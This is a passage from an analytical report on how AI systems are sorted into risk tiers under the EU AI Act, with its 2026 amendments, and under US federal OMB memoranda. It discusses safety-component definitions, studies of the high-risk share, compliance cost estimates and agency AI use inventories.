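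Whether the combustion software falls in the tier depends on how the appliance is built. If a separate sensor shuts off the gas when carbon monoxide builds up, whatever the AI does, a fault in the AI might only waste fuel, and the software would then fall outside the tier. This gives manufacturers a better incentive than the filter does, because they leave the tier by making the product safer, not by removing a useful feature. The draft does not make clear, though, whether a provider may assume that such safeguards work when it assesses a failure.

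The scheduling software is harder to classify than it looks, because heating that switches off during a cold spell could seriously harm a frail person who lives alone. The European Commission partly concedes this in a footnote, where it says thermostats may be safety components depending on their design and foreseeable use, particularly by children and vulnerable people.

### The 2026 corrections

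The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, revised the rule. The rule was due to apply from August 2027 and will now apply from August 2028, so no manufacturer ever had to comply with the original version. According to the preamble, the old definition was unclear and risked extending the tier "beyond what is justified by the risk-based approach". The law firm DLA Piper likewise describes practical uncertainty about when an AI function counted as a safety component rather than a convenience or performance feature.

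The regulation made four changes:

- The definition in Article 3(14) now explains that a part fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property. The failure test remains.
- Paragraph 1a of Article 6 excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
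- Paragraph 1b brings back any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.
- Paragraph 1c disregards an outside assessment that a product needs solely because of other risks, such as interference with the radio spectrum. Interference that affects health or safety still counts.

Paragraph 1c takes the Wi-Fi heater out of the tier. The Commission had suggested in its draft that "safety component" could be read as excluding radio risks, but that reading would not have removed the heater, because its AI guards against fire. The problem was in the condition about outside assessment, so lawmakers fixed it there.

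The fix treats both heaters alike by excluding them, although the AI in either could fail to prevent a fire. It probably also excludes most other radio equipment, because the radio directive never requires an outside check on safety grounds. A smart thermostat that could endanger people would be a safety component, but it would not be high-risk if the radio directive were the only Annex I law covering it. Ordinary safety rules still apply to such products, so the exclusion is reasonable if those rules are adequate for faulty AI.

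### Does paragraph 1a exclude anything?

Paragraph 1a changes very little, although it looks like a broad exemption. It cannot exclude a system meant to prevent harm, because such a system is not used "solely" for convenience. Paragraph 1b brings back every system whose failure would endanger people. That leaves only systems that neither prevent harm nor endanger anyone, and the original definition already excluded almost all of these.

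There may be one exception, because the failure test in Article 3(14) covers danger to "persons or property", while paragraph 1b mentions only health and safety. Suppose scheduling software built into a gas boiler fails while a holiday home is empty, and the pipes freeze and burst, damaging property but hurting nobody. The software could be a safety component under the original definition, but paragraph 1a of the new text seems to exclude it, and paragraph 1b does not clearly bring it back.

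| AI system | Intended purpose | Possible result of failure | Safety component under the original text? | Under the 2026 text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision system that stops a robot | Prevent injury | Robot hits a worker | Yes | Yes |
| Combustion software without a separate safeguard | Save fuel | Carbon monoxide | Yes | Yes, by 1b |
| Lift door timing | Efficient operation | Door injures a passenger | Yes | Yes, by 1b |
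| Heating schedule in an empty house | Save energy | Burst pipes | Probably | Doubtful |
| Music recommendations in a toy | Entertainment | Unwelcome song | No | No |

Even in the case of the burst pipes, a court could hold that software able to flood a house is not used solely for "non-safety related aspects". The preamble to the amendment mentions risks to property as well as to people, and if lawmakers meant to exclude property damage, they did not explain why.

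The Commission's draft guidelines on the original definition had already taken much the same position as paragraphs 1a and 1b. They did not treat optimisation and comfort as safety functions, but software could still be a safety component if its failure would be dangerous. On that reading, most AI in washing machines, refrigerators and televisions was outside the high-risk tier. The main effect of paragraph 1a is therefore to make a non-binding interpretation binding. This helps manufacturers that would otherwise have classified a harmless feature as high-risk out of caution. However, a careless manufacturer may see the word "optimisation" in paragraph 1a and never analyse what happens when its software fails.

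### Who wanted the change

In February 2026, the industry group DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) called for AI in machinery and radio equipment to be regulated through the laws for those products, a much bigger change than a clearer definition. The European Parliament sought a broader version of this change by moving product laws from Section A to Section B, so that the Act's high-risk duties would no longer have applied directly.

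The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, refused. The three institutions had already agreed to postpone the high-risk rules, as the legal news site Conventus Law notes, so the remaining dispute was about how the Act should fit with product law. Talks on 28 April collapsed after twelve hours. Bracy (2026), in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*, reports that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted lighter rules for industrial AI because many products were already regulated, and that Siemens called for an end to "double regulation". Arba Kokalari, a negotiator from the centre-right European People's Party, said that the Council had to show it was serious about cutting overlapping rules.

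Brando Benifei, Parliament's lead negotiator on AI, objected that moving every law would split the Act into "twelve separate compliance logics". Laura Caroli, a former adviser to Benifei who had helped negotiate the original Act, warned that the delay could undermine the work on common technical standards. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak complained that companies that had prepared for the rules now faced chaos.

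Both sides had a point. A manufacturer that must follow two sets of rules for one product may do the same work twice, and its product regulator knows the product better than an AI regulator does. But most product laws were not written to address biased training data or unpredictable software, and adding rules on these problems to twelve laws separately would probably produce twelve different results.

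Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, according to Böcker and Strehlau (2026). It moved only machinery to Section B and left the other eleven laws in Section A. The new wording on safety components seems to have emerged late in the negotiations, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a table comparing the institutions' positions, has a recital on the subject only in the draft agreement column. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the final text on 16 June. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, concludes that the whole package weakens the Act and emboldens industry lobbying.

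### Machinery

AI in machinery can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but the duties that apply to it will now come from the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add AI requirements to that regulation through delegated acts, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The additions must reflect the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must also provide a consistent level of protection.

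Ståhl and Romani (2026), two officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, object to the move in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They imagine a warehouse forklift with AI that is supposed to brake before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind boxes, the system does not recognise a person, and the driver has to brake by hand. Without records, nobody can establish whether the sensors, the training data or the AI itself was at fault. They argue that manufacturers now face uncertainty until 2028 and that technical standards cannot create protections missing from the law. They also warn that narrowing the definition of a safety component any further could exclude braking systems like this one.

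The current definition does not do that, since preventing collisions is plainly a safety purpose. The complaint about limbo is also weaker than it sounds. The Act's duties for AI in lifts or toys do not start until 2 August 2028 either, so machinery has no duties before then because of the postponement, not because the Act treats it differently. Machinery will lack duties that apply to other products only if the Commission misses its deadline, which could well happen, since it was months late with its draft guidelines on classification.

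The officials have a stronger case when they worry that some safeguards will be lost in the transfer. Article 26 of the AI Act, which puts duties on deployers, no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. Among other things, it requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Article 26 is not among the provisions that the delegated acts must reflect, so the Commission has no clear obligation to replace it.

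### Trimming duplicate duties

Lawmakers chose a milder remedy for the laws that stayed in Section A. Under Article 2(13), the Commission can use delegated acts to limit particular duties where a product law already gives equivalent or better protection, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall. These duties include risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and quality management. The Commission must adopt the acts by 2 August 2027, a year before the duties begin, and specify which systems and requirements they cover.

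This deals with a different problem from paragraphs 1a to 1c. The system remains high-risk, but its provider no longer has to do the same thing twice. A duty that only repeats another prevents no additional harm, so removing it saves money without reducing safety. Deciding when two duties are equivalent is difficult. For example, a product law may require a thorough analysis of mechanical hazards but no check on whether an AI system performs worse for some groups of people.

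It is hard to predict how much the Commission will trim. In the preamble to the amendment, lawmakers maintain that the AI Act addresses risks specific to AI and complements product law "without duplicating" it. If that is right, the Commission has little to remove under Article 2(13). Providers can already combine the Act's paperwork with the files they keep under product law, and the Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidance on how to do so.

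Lawmakers also confirmed that including high-risk AI in a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body. If the product law allows self-assessment against official standards, the manufacturer can still choose it, but must then also follow standards or common specifications that cover the AI Act's requirements. Until those exist, a firm with high-risk AI in its product cannot use this option.

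Many products will avoid the new duties beyond 2 August 2028, because the Act's transition rule exempts systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. If a manufacturer sells even one unit of a model before that date, the exemption also covers identical units sold later. A boiler maker could therefore launch a model in July 2028 and sell it for years without meeting the new duties. The company would then have a reason not to make major software improvements, even ones that made the boiler safer, because that could end the exemption.

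## How many systems the EU's high-risk tier catches, and what that costs

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it forecast that no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. It reasoned that the tier should be small because it was meant for exceptional circumstances, and did not classify a sample of systems to get the figure. The Commission conceded that it could not be precise because lawmakers had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses.

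The forecast mattered because the Commission used it to calculate the cost of the duties. The Commission estimated that they would cost about €3 billion in 2025 if every AI system in the EU had to comply, and took 5% to 15% of that to reach €100 million to €500 million. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) prepared cost estimates for the Commission and assumed a share of 10%. They projected a cost of about €1.5 billion for 2025, including outside assessments, and warned that nobody knew the real share. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, Axel Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, disputed the 10%, pointed to the Act's broad definition of high-risk AI and asked for an assessment to replace the original.

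### Three German counts

appliedAI (2023), in *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, classified 106 examples of AI that companies use internally. appliedAI is a German initiative that promotes AI in industry. Its examples came from public sources and covered ten business functions, such as purchasing and marketing. Nineteen of them (18%) were high-risk, 44 (42%) were low-risk, 42 (40%) were unclear and one was possibly prohibited. Nine of the ten human resources tools were high-risk, while 13 of the 14 marketing and sales tools were low-risk, so the overall share depends heavily on how many tools each function contributes.

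In appliedAI's study, between 18% and 58% of systems could be high-risk, depending on how the unclear cases are classified. Many cases were unclear because of wording in the drafts of the Act. For instance, appliedAI could not tell whether a company that looks for money laundering because the law requires it is acting on behalf of the police. The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines put such checks by an accounting firm outside the high-risk tier, so a repeat of the study would probably find fewer unclear cases. appliedAI also expected companies in doubt to classify their systems as high-risk to be safe.

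Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, classified 160 of 514 AI projects (31%) as high-risk under the Commission's 2021 draft. They took their sample from a public database in which German companies and researchers describe their own AI projects, and discarded entries that were too vague to judge. Two computer scientists and a lawyer classified the rest and agreed on a tier for 514.

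Of those 160 projects, 98 were medical devices. Excluding them lowers the high-risk share to 15%, the top of the Commission's forecast. Only 25 projects, or 5% of the database, were high-risk because of the Annex III list, and the other 135 because of product law. The Annex III count is probably too low, because the database did not systematically cover government systems, which account for much of that list.

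The largest count is the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, published in 2026. The institute, a non-profit, used a language model to collect 2,451 uses of AI from the public descriptions of 628 German start-ups. Five language models voted on the risk tier of each use, and human experts checked the results. The institute could classify 559 of the firms:

- 142 firms (25.4%) had at least one high-risk use.
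- 147 firms (26.3%) had only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.
- 270 firms (48.3%) were low-risk.

The Commission's forecast was about applications, but the institute counted firms, classifying each by its riskiest use. Its conclusion that the high-risk share significantly exceeds the forecast therefore does not follow. The start-ups averaged about four uses each, so the 25.4% figure is compatible with very different shares of high-risk uses. If each of the 142 high-risk firms had only one high-risk use, about 6% of the 2,451 uses would be high-risk, near the bottom of the forecast. If most of their uses were high-risk, the share would be well above it.

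| Study | What it counted | Law it applied | High-risk share | Unclear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| appliedAI | 106 internal company tools | Drafts from 2021–22 | 18% | 42, kept in the total |
| Hauer and colleagues | 514 self-registered projects | Draft from 2021 | 31% | 21, left out |
| appliedAI Institute for Europe | 559 start-ups, by riskiest use | Final Act, without the filter | 25% | 69, left out |

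Treating unclear cases differently would change the order of the three figures. If appliedAI had left out its 42 unclear systems, as the other two studies did, its share would have been 30%. If the institute had kept its 69 unclear firms in the total, its share would have been 23%. The three figures are therefore not evidence of a trend.

None of the samples is representative, and all are German. The law also changed between the studies. The 2021 draft, for example, did not list life and health insurance pricing and had no filter. The institute worked from the final Act but ignored the filter for lack of guidance, so some of its 142 high-risk firms may be able to leave the tier. The institute finished its study before the 2026 amendments and expected them to change only the timetable, but they also removed some products from the tier.

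### A wrong forecast is not over-classification

If a representative sample showed that a quarter of all AI applications were high-risk, the Commission's forecast would be too low. Businesses would pay more in total than lawmakers expected, and national authorities would need more staff.

But this would not show that the Act over-classifies AI. All three studies assessed whether systems fit the Act's description of high-risk AI, and none measured how much harm those systems do or how much of it the Act's duties would prevent. A tier that covers a quarter of all AI could be well drawn if dangerous uses are common, while a tier that covers 2% could still consist mostly of harmless tools.

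A small high-risk tier does not show that the law covers the right systems. Hauer and colleagues found that 61% of their projects were low-risk and took this as an indication that nobody need fear over-regulation, but it shows only that most of those projects would fall outside the rules. They also questioned whether every system outside the rules was harmless, giving weather forecasting and smart home applications as examples. If some of those are dangerous, the Act under-classifies them.

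The kinds of systems in the high-risk tier are somewhat more informative than their number. Most of the high-risk projects in the study by Hauer and colleagues were medical devices, which were already among the most heavily regulated systems in Germany. That is a reason to think many of them belong in a strict tier, although device law can misjudge a product too.

A better test would measure how often a sample of high-risk systems causes harm with and without the duties. Researchers cannot do this for listed uses yet, because the duties do not start until December 2027. The Act's transition rule may then help, because it exempts older systems until their design changes, and these will be in use alongside similar systems that have to comply.

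### How well people classify

Even if the law defines the high-risk tier well, firms may misclassify their systems. It is hard to measure how often this happens because real products have no official correct classifications. Most researchers have instead measured how closely classifications of the same system agree, or observed where classification is difficult.

Experts often disagree at first. The three reviewers in the study by Hauer and colleagues independently chose the same tier for 60.5% of the 514 projects, compared with about 26% if they had assigned tiers at random. For 27% of the projects, at least one reviewer was unsure. They usually resolved disagreements quickly, because the computer scientists had misread the law or the lawyer had misunderstood the technology. But they did not agree noticeably more often as they gained experience. The 60.5% also slightly overstates their agreement,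 since it leaves out 21 projects that they never resolved, including eight where the difficulty was the term "safety component".

People without legal training find the task harder. For *Self-Service or Not?*, researchers from the Technical University of Munich and Siemens built a web tool that turns the Act's rules into a series of questions. They tested it on 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff.

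Eleven of the employees classified a system from their own work while the researchers watched. They had trouble deciding whether their software was an "AI system" and what counted as a safety component. Several answered the tool's questions about prohibited practices by considering how someone might misuse the system instead of its intended use, which often led to a wrong classification. Ten later answered a questionnaire, and only half of them felt confident about classifying a system with the tool on their own.

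The other 67 employees used the tool alone, and 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine singled out the question about whether EU product law covers the system and requires an outside assessment, which requires knowing the scope and procedures of some 20 laws. The employees rated access to an expert as the most helpful form of support, but only 9% clicked on the expert's contact details. The researchers saw several misclassifications but did not calculate a rate, so their study is better evidence of where people go wrong than of how often they do so.

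An earlier experiment by Hanif and colleagues (2024) did focus on accuracy. They turned the Act's rules into a decision tree and tested whether people without legal expertise could use it to classify AI systems. *Self-Service or Not?* describes the results as early evidence that such people can, but the experiment used a draft of the Act that lawmakers later changed.

*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested whether an automated classifier could identify the risk tier of AI systems from descriptions generated for the test. The classifier found 88% of the high-risk systems, and 82% of the systems it labelled high-risk were labelled correctly. Real products are probably harder to classify, because a description written to illustrate a tier is likely to include the facts that determine the tier, while a company's website may leave them out.

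The start-up study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe used real products. The five models' majority vote matched the experts' final verdict for 501 of the 559 firms, or 89.6%. Of the 58 mismatches, 49 were firms that the models had classified as high-risk and the experts judged low-risk. The models put 197 firms in the high-risk tier, and the experts removed 55 and added none. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now outdated, and newer ones may do better. But a firm that relied on such a model without checking could easily have taken on duties that did not apply to it.

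The true error rate may be higher than these figures, because the experts saw the models' labels before deciding and may have accepted some they would not have chosen themselves. Labels that were too lenient would be especially easy to miss, since an expert who sees a plausible low-risk label on ordinary business software has little reason to look further. The experts added no firms to the high-risk tier, but this is weak evidence that the models missed none.

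Some systems are hard for anyone to classify because the answer depends on a small detail. The institute gives the example of shift-planning software, which might be low-risk if it relies on the expected number of customers but could easily become high-risk if it considers the characteristics of individual employees. A product description may not include that detail.

### What compliance costs

In the best-known cost estimate, Renda and colleagues calculated that a firm with 50 employees and one high-risk product would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year. Their main source was Koen Cobbaert, a health software expert at Philips, who described what a 100-person firm would pay to bring one medical device to the EU market. Renda and colleagues applied those costs to AI. Six of the eleven people who gave written feedback at a workshop thought these estimates were the most realistic.

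The biggest item is a quality management system, which is a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products. For a firm with 100 employees and no such system, the estimate breaks down as follows:

| Item | First-year cost (€) |
|---|---|
| Setting up a quality management system and training staff | 81,700–161,700 |
| Setting up an information security system | 30,000 |
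| Outside audits of both systems | 65,100–97,650 |
| Writing documents for the systems and the product | 13,200–33,200 |
| Outside review of the product documents | 3,000–7,500 |
| One full-time employee to maintain compliance | 62,400 |
| Annual outside audit | 9,000 |
| Total | 264,400–401,450 |

To estimate these costs for smaller firms, Renda and colleagues assumed that about half of most set-up costs do not depend on firm size. They treated the costs of the compliance employee and the annual audit as entirely fixed. By their formula, a ten-person firm would pay about €177,000 to €252,000, and a 50-person firm that already had a quality management system would pay €159,000 to €202,000.

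The Commission's estimate was much lower, at €6,000 to €7,000 per system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 if the system needs an outside assessment. It started from another figure in the same study, about €29,000 a year for meeting the requirements on data, record-keeping, information, human oversight and accuracy. It took out accuracy testing, which a competent firm would do anyway, and human oversight, which is mostly a cost for the customer. It then cut the remainder by about a third to exclude work that firms already do. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff also left out the quality management system because they believed that most AI companies already had one and that including it would be "misleading".

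The Center for Data Innovation (2021), a think tank critical of the Act, did include it and warned that a business with up to 50 employees could pay as much as €400,000 for one high-risk product. A Commission official told Tech Monitor that the claim was false and that the think tank had confused the Commission's assessment with the supporting study. The think tank also seems to have used the wrong row of that study, which gives an upper estimate of €319,000 for a firm of 50 employees and €401,450 for a firm of 100.

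Even the €216,000 estimate is probably too high for many firms. Most systems on the Annex III list do not need an outside assessment, because the Act lets their providers check compliance themselves. Without the outside audits and reviews, the estimate for a 50-person firm falls by roughly €60,000 to €88,000. Many firms will also already have some kind of quality management system.

Other assumptions make the estimate too low. Renda and colleagues valued in-house work at €32 an hour, which most experts at their workshop thought too low for AI specialists. They left out legal fees, the time staff spend answering an assessor's objections, and the income a firm loses while it waits for certification. They also counted separately the €29,000 a year that it takes to meet the requirements. They finished in April 2021, three years before lawmakers passed the final Act.

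The appliedAI Institute for Europe still relied on the estimate in 2026, when it put the cost of compliance at roughly €200,000 to €300,000 for one high-risk system. That figure is reasonable for a start-up with a single product, but most of the expense is for setting up and running firm-wide compliance systems. Once a 100-person firm has paid for those, the documents and outside review for a second product would cost €13,000 to €37,500 by the same figures. Multiplying the first-year cost by the number of high-risk systems in Europe would therefore greatly overstate the total.

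The case for a generous exemption depends on the duties being expensive, and their cost is disputed. The invented example at the start assumed a cost of €250,000 per system, which is within the range for a 50-person firm. At that cost, exempting 700 of the 1,000 systems was worthwhile even if it released about 30 harmful ones. At the Commission's highest figure, €14,500 per system, the same exemption would save only about €3 million after €10,000 of paperwork for each exempted system, and releasing a single harmful system would wipe out that gain.

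### Reluctance, delay and funding

No firm has had to comply with the high-risk duties yet, so most evidence on indirect costs is about what businesses expect. Some of Renda and colleagues' interviewees said they might avoid building regulated AI altogether. In 2023, appliedAI reported that AI vendors were finding customers very reluctant to use a system if there was any chance it was high-risk. If that is typical, a harmless tool can lose customers simply because its tier is unclear. But vendors who want lighter rules have reason to emphasise such stories, and appliedAI did not count the lost customers.

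There is no good measure of delayed launches or missing features either. Renda and colleagues called delayed market entry a major cost but did not quantify it. Comparing a strict market with a lenient one revealed the missing stents, and a similar comparison may eventually be possible for AI products that companies sell in the United States but hold back from the EU. The effect of the AI rules would be harder to isolate, because companies can hold products back for other reasons, such as data protection law.

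The appliedAI Institute for Europe compared the money that start-ups in each tier had raised and found no sign that investors were avoiding the high-risk firms. High-risk firms had raised an average of €7.2 million, compared with €5.7 million for low-risk firms and €8.7 million for firms with transparency duties. A few very well-funded firms pull the averages up, and the median in each group was between €1.4 million and €2.4 million.

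This is weak evidence that the tier has no effect on investment. The institute collected the data in July 2024, the month before the Act came into force, and counted all the money each firm had ever raised. Investors had committed much of it before they could know the final rules. They may take more notice of the tier as December 2027 approaches, since a first-year bill of €216,000 to €319,000 would use roughly a tenth to a fifth of what the median start-up has raised.

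## US federal agencies: from rights- and safety-impacting to high-impact AI

The EU's high-risk duties have yet to start, but US federal agencies have been sorting their own AI tools by risk since 2024 and publishing the results. They follow rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' budgets and management. The rules cover only the government's own use of AI, excluding national security systems. Each agency classifies the tools it uses, much as providers do under the EU's filter, so the published lists show what happens when the body that wants a tool also decides how risky it is.

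### The 2024 scheme

OMB created two overlapping categories in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memorandum known as M-24-10. AI was rights-impacting if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action about a particular person or organisation, and that decision or action had a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. AI was safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or served as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

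"A principal basis" is hard to interpret. A tool may supply one reason among several, and the word "a" suggests that a decision can have more than one principal basis. The definitions in M-24-10 and the memorandum that replaced it do not explain the phrase.

OMB added to the test a list of 28 purposes, 14 for each category, and told agencies to presume that AI used for any of them was in the tier. The list applied more broadly than the definition, because the AI only had to "control or significantly influence" the outcome. A tool that ranked job applicants for a manager would normally have been in the tier, even if the agency thought the manager's own judgement was the real basis for hiring.

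An agency could rebut the presumption by showing that the tool did not meet the definition. Only the agency's chief AI officer could decide this, after a documented risk assessment of the tool in its specific context. The officer had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days with supporting evidence, publish a summary and certify every year that the decision still held.

From 1 December 2024, agencies had to stop using any AI in the tier that did not meet OMB's minimum practices, unless OMB granted an extension of up to a year. The practices included an impact assessment, testing in realistic conditions, an independent evaluation and regular monitoring. For rights-impacting AI, agencies also had to test for discrimination, consult affected groups, tell people about decisions that went against them and, where practicable, let them opt out.

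### One category since 2025

In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memo merged the rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories into one, high-impact AI.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting | High-impact |
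| Definition | Principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights, or with the potential to affect safety significantly | Principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights, access to services, health, safety, infrastructure or strategic assets |
| The list covers | AI that controls or significantly influences a listed outcome | AI that serves as a principal basis for a listed decision or action |
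| Who can rebut the presumption | The chief AI officer, who reports to OMB within 30 days | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer in writing; OMB can ask to see the decision |
| Pilots | Covered, apart from vendor evaluations and controlled tests | Exempt if small, short and certified by the chief AI officer |
| Deadline for the minimum practices | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

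The main change from the 2024 definitions to the 2025 ones was to the list of uses presumed to be in the tier. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) describes the change as a move from AI that can "control or significantly influence" an outcome to AI that is the principal basis for it, but the principal-basis test was already in the 2024 definitions. In 2024, a tool that significantly influenced a listed decision was in the tier until the chief AI officer took it out. The 2025 list covers only AI that already serves as a principal basis, which is usually the point in dispute. An official who decides that a tool is not a principal basis could therefore conclude that the presumption never arose. This wording encourages officials to skip the written note, but doing so is risky because another passage in M-25-21 still requires one for any use "in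 these categories".

The list no longer includes detecting student cheating, influencing admissions, screening tenants, valuing homes, detecting emotions or deception, advising on child custody, protecting election systems or controlling industrial emissions. AI used for these purposes can still be high-impact if it meets the definition, which mentions education and housing. The definition no longer mentions the environment, so software that controls emissions counts only if it also affects something the definition still covers, such as human health.

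Other changes made the list more accurate or longer. The 2024 list covered any AI that moved a robot in a workplace, however small the robot, while the 2025 list requires a potential for significant injury. The 2024 list covered live translation that directly informs an agency's decision only if no competent interpreter was present, and the 2025 list covers it with or without one. OMB also added the reassignment of workers to new tasks or teams.

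High-impact AI must meet seven minimum practices:

- testing before deployment
- an impact assessment, which someone not involved in development must review
- monitoring for harmful effects
- training for the people who operate the tool
- human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- a way for users and the public to give feedback

The high-impact tier no longer requires agencies to notify people of adverse decisions or offer an opt-out. Over-classifying a harmless tool is therefore less burdensome, but the tier also prevents less harm when a tool is dangerous.

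A chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular tool if following it would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that this process carried over from 2024. The officer must report a waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year.

### What the agencies reported

Agencies must list their AI uses in a public inventory at least once a year. Published figures for the 2024 inventory differ because some agencies filed late. On 17 December 2024, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) contained 1,757 uses from 37 agencies, of which 227, or 13%, were rights- or safety-impacting. Clare Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, gave the same share the following month in *AI in Action* (Martorana, 2025). By 23 January 2025, OMB's updated *2024 Federal Agency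 AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) contained 2,133 uses from 41 agencies, of which 351, or 16.5%, were rights- or safety-impacting.

The four late additions were the departments of Justice, Education and Transportation and the National Credit Union Administration. They added 376 uses, including 124 in the tier, all from Justice. The 13% figure therefore leaves out Justice, which includes the FBI. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* puts growth in the following year at 105% because it starts from the earlier total; growth from the final total was 69%.

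The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 AI uses, of which 445 (12.3%) are high-impact. Agencies put another 110 in a new category for uses that are presumed high-impact but that the agency judged not to meet the definition. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which tabulates OMB's consolidated file, warns that a search for "high-impact" will wrongly add these 110 to the total.

| Agency | 2024: in the tier / all uses | Share | 2025: high-impact / all uses | Share |
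|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 145 / 229 | 63% | 215 / 367 | 59% |
| Justice | 124 / 240 | 52% | 114 / 314 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 34 / 183 | 19% | 55 / 238 | 23% |
| Energy | 3 / 79 | 4% | 29 / 340 | 9% |
| Social Security | 9 / 23 | 39% | 9 / 33 | 27% |
| Health and Human Services | 4 / 271 | 1% | 2 / 447 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 0 / 18 | 0% | 1 / 425 | 0.2% |
| All agencies | 351 / 2,133 | 16.5% | 445 / 3,611 | 12.3% |

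The fall from 16.5% to 12.3% is partly due to a change in what NASA reported. Its list grew from 18 uses to 425 because it began to include research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the share fell from 16.6% to 13.9%, so NASA accounts for about a third of the drop.

Brookings offers a cleaner comparison, matching more than 1,000 uses that appeared in both years under the same agency and name. Of those that had been rights- or safety-impacting, 175 became high-impact and 32 did not. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement tools at the Justice Department, including software that triages threats for FBI field offices. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the tool was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses moved up to high-impact, including tools for medical billing and diagnosis.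 This suggests modest loosening, although Brookings could not match many uses because they had no stable identifier.

The differences between agencies are harder to explain. Veterans Affairs reported nearly half of all high-impact uses, and Health and Human Services reported two. Some of the gap reflects their work, since Veterans Affairs treats patients in its own hospitals while much of Health and Human Services funds research or pays for care. But Brookings counted 89 health and medical uses at Health and Human Services, and it would be surprising if no more than two affected anyone's treatment or safety. Probably either Veterans Affairs is applying the test too broadly or Health and Human Services is applying it too narrowly, but the totals aren't enough to tell which.

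### Some tools put through the test

Veterans Affairs rates a call-centre voice bot as high-impact, although the bot only answers calls and transfers them, and makes no decisions about benefits. The 2025 list covers the "ability to apply for" critical federal services as well as decisions on applications. If the bot misunderstands a veteran and ends the call, the veteran may never make a claim, and no official will know that one was missed. M-25-21 treats an AI system that "silently declines to take an action" as a possible source of risk. The label is therefore right if the bot is the main way veterans reach the department, and probably too strict if callers can easily reach a person.

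The same department's tool for summarising clinical data is a clearer case. Doctors use summaries because they lack time to read everything. If a summary omits a drug allergy, the doctor may prescribe the drug, and the summary will have been a principal basis for that choice even though the doctor made it and could have opened the full record. Testing is also well suited to catching such omissions, because the department can compare a sample of summaries with the full records.

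The Department of Energy's inventory had a better candidate for over-classification. Oak Ridge National Laboratory had rated two Microsoft office assistants, Copilot for Microsoft 365 and Copilot Studio, as high-impact. An assistant that drafts emails and summarizes reports is not normally a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report such ordinary uses in bulk. The department removed both tools from the high-impact tier in April 2026.

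Critics see the opposite error in hiring. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that most hiring AI is not high-impact. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reports that the advice covers writing job announcements, evaluating applicants, checking files before an offer and analysing hiring data. Tools that write job announcements or analyse hiring data are easy cases because they don't judge applicants. Evaluating applicants is different, because the list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes pre-employment screening and hiring.

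OPM reasons that AI is generally not a principal basis for a decision when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the decision's logic and then adopts the AI's work. It adds that human oversight alone does not exempt a tool, and that the official's own review has to justify the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called the conclusion on applicants the "most striking example" in the memo. A tool could assess, summarise and recommend candidates, clearly influence who gets the job, and still have none of the safeguards.

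OPM's condition is met if an official reads the files of ten finalists and uses AI summaries as a check, but not if a tool ranks 500 applicants and the official reads only the top 20. The other 480 are rejected on the ranking alone. An agency that applied the condition strictly would put the ranking tool in the high-impact tier, but an agency in a hurry could easily adopt OPM's general conclusion and ignore the condition. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) rated its own résumé screener high-impact before retiring it in 2026.

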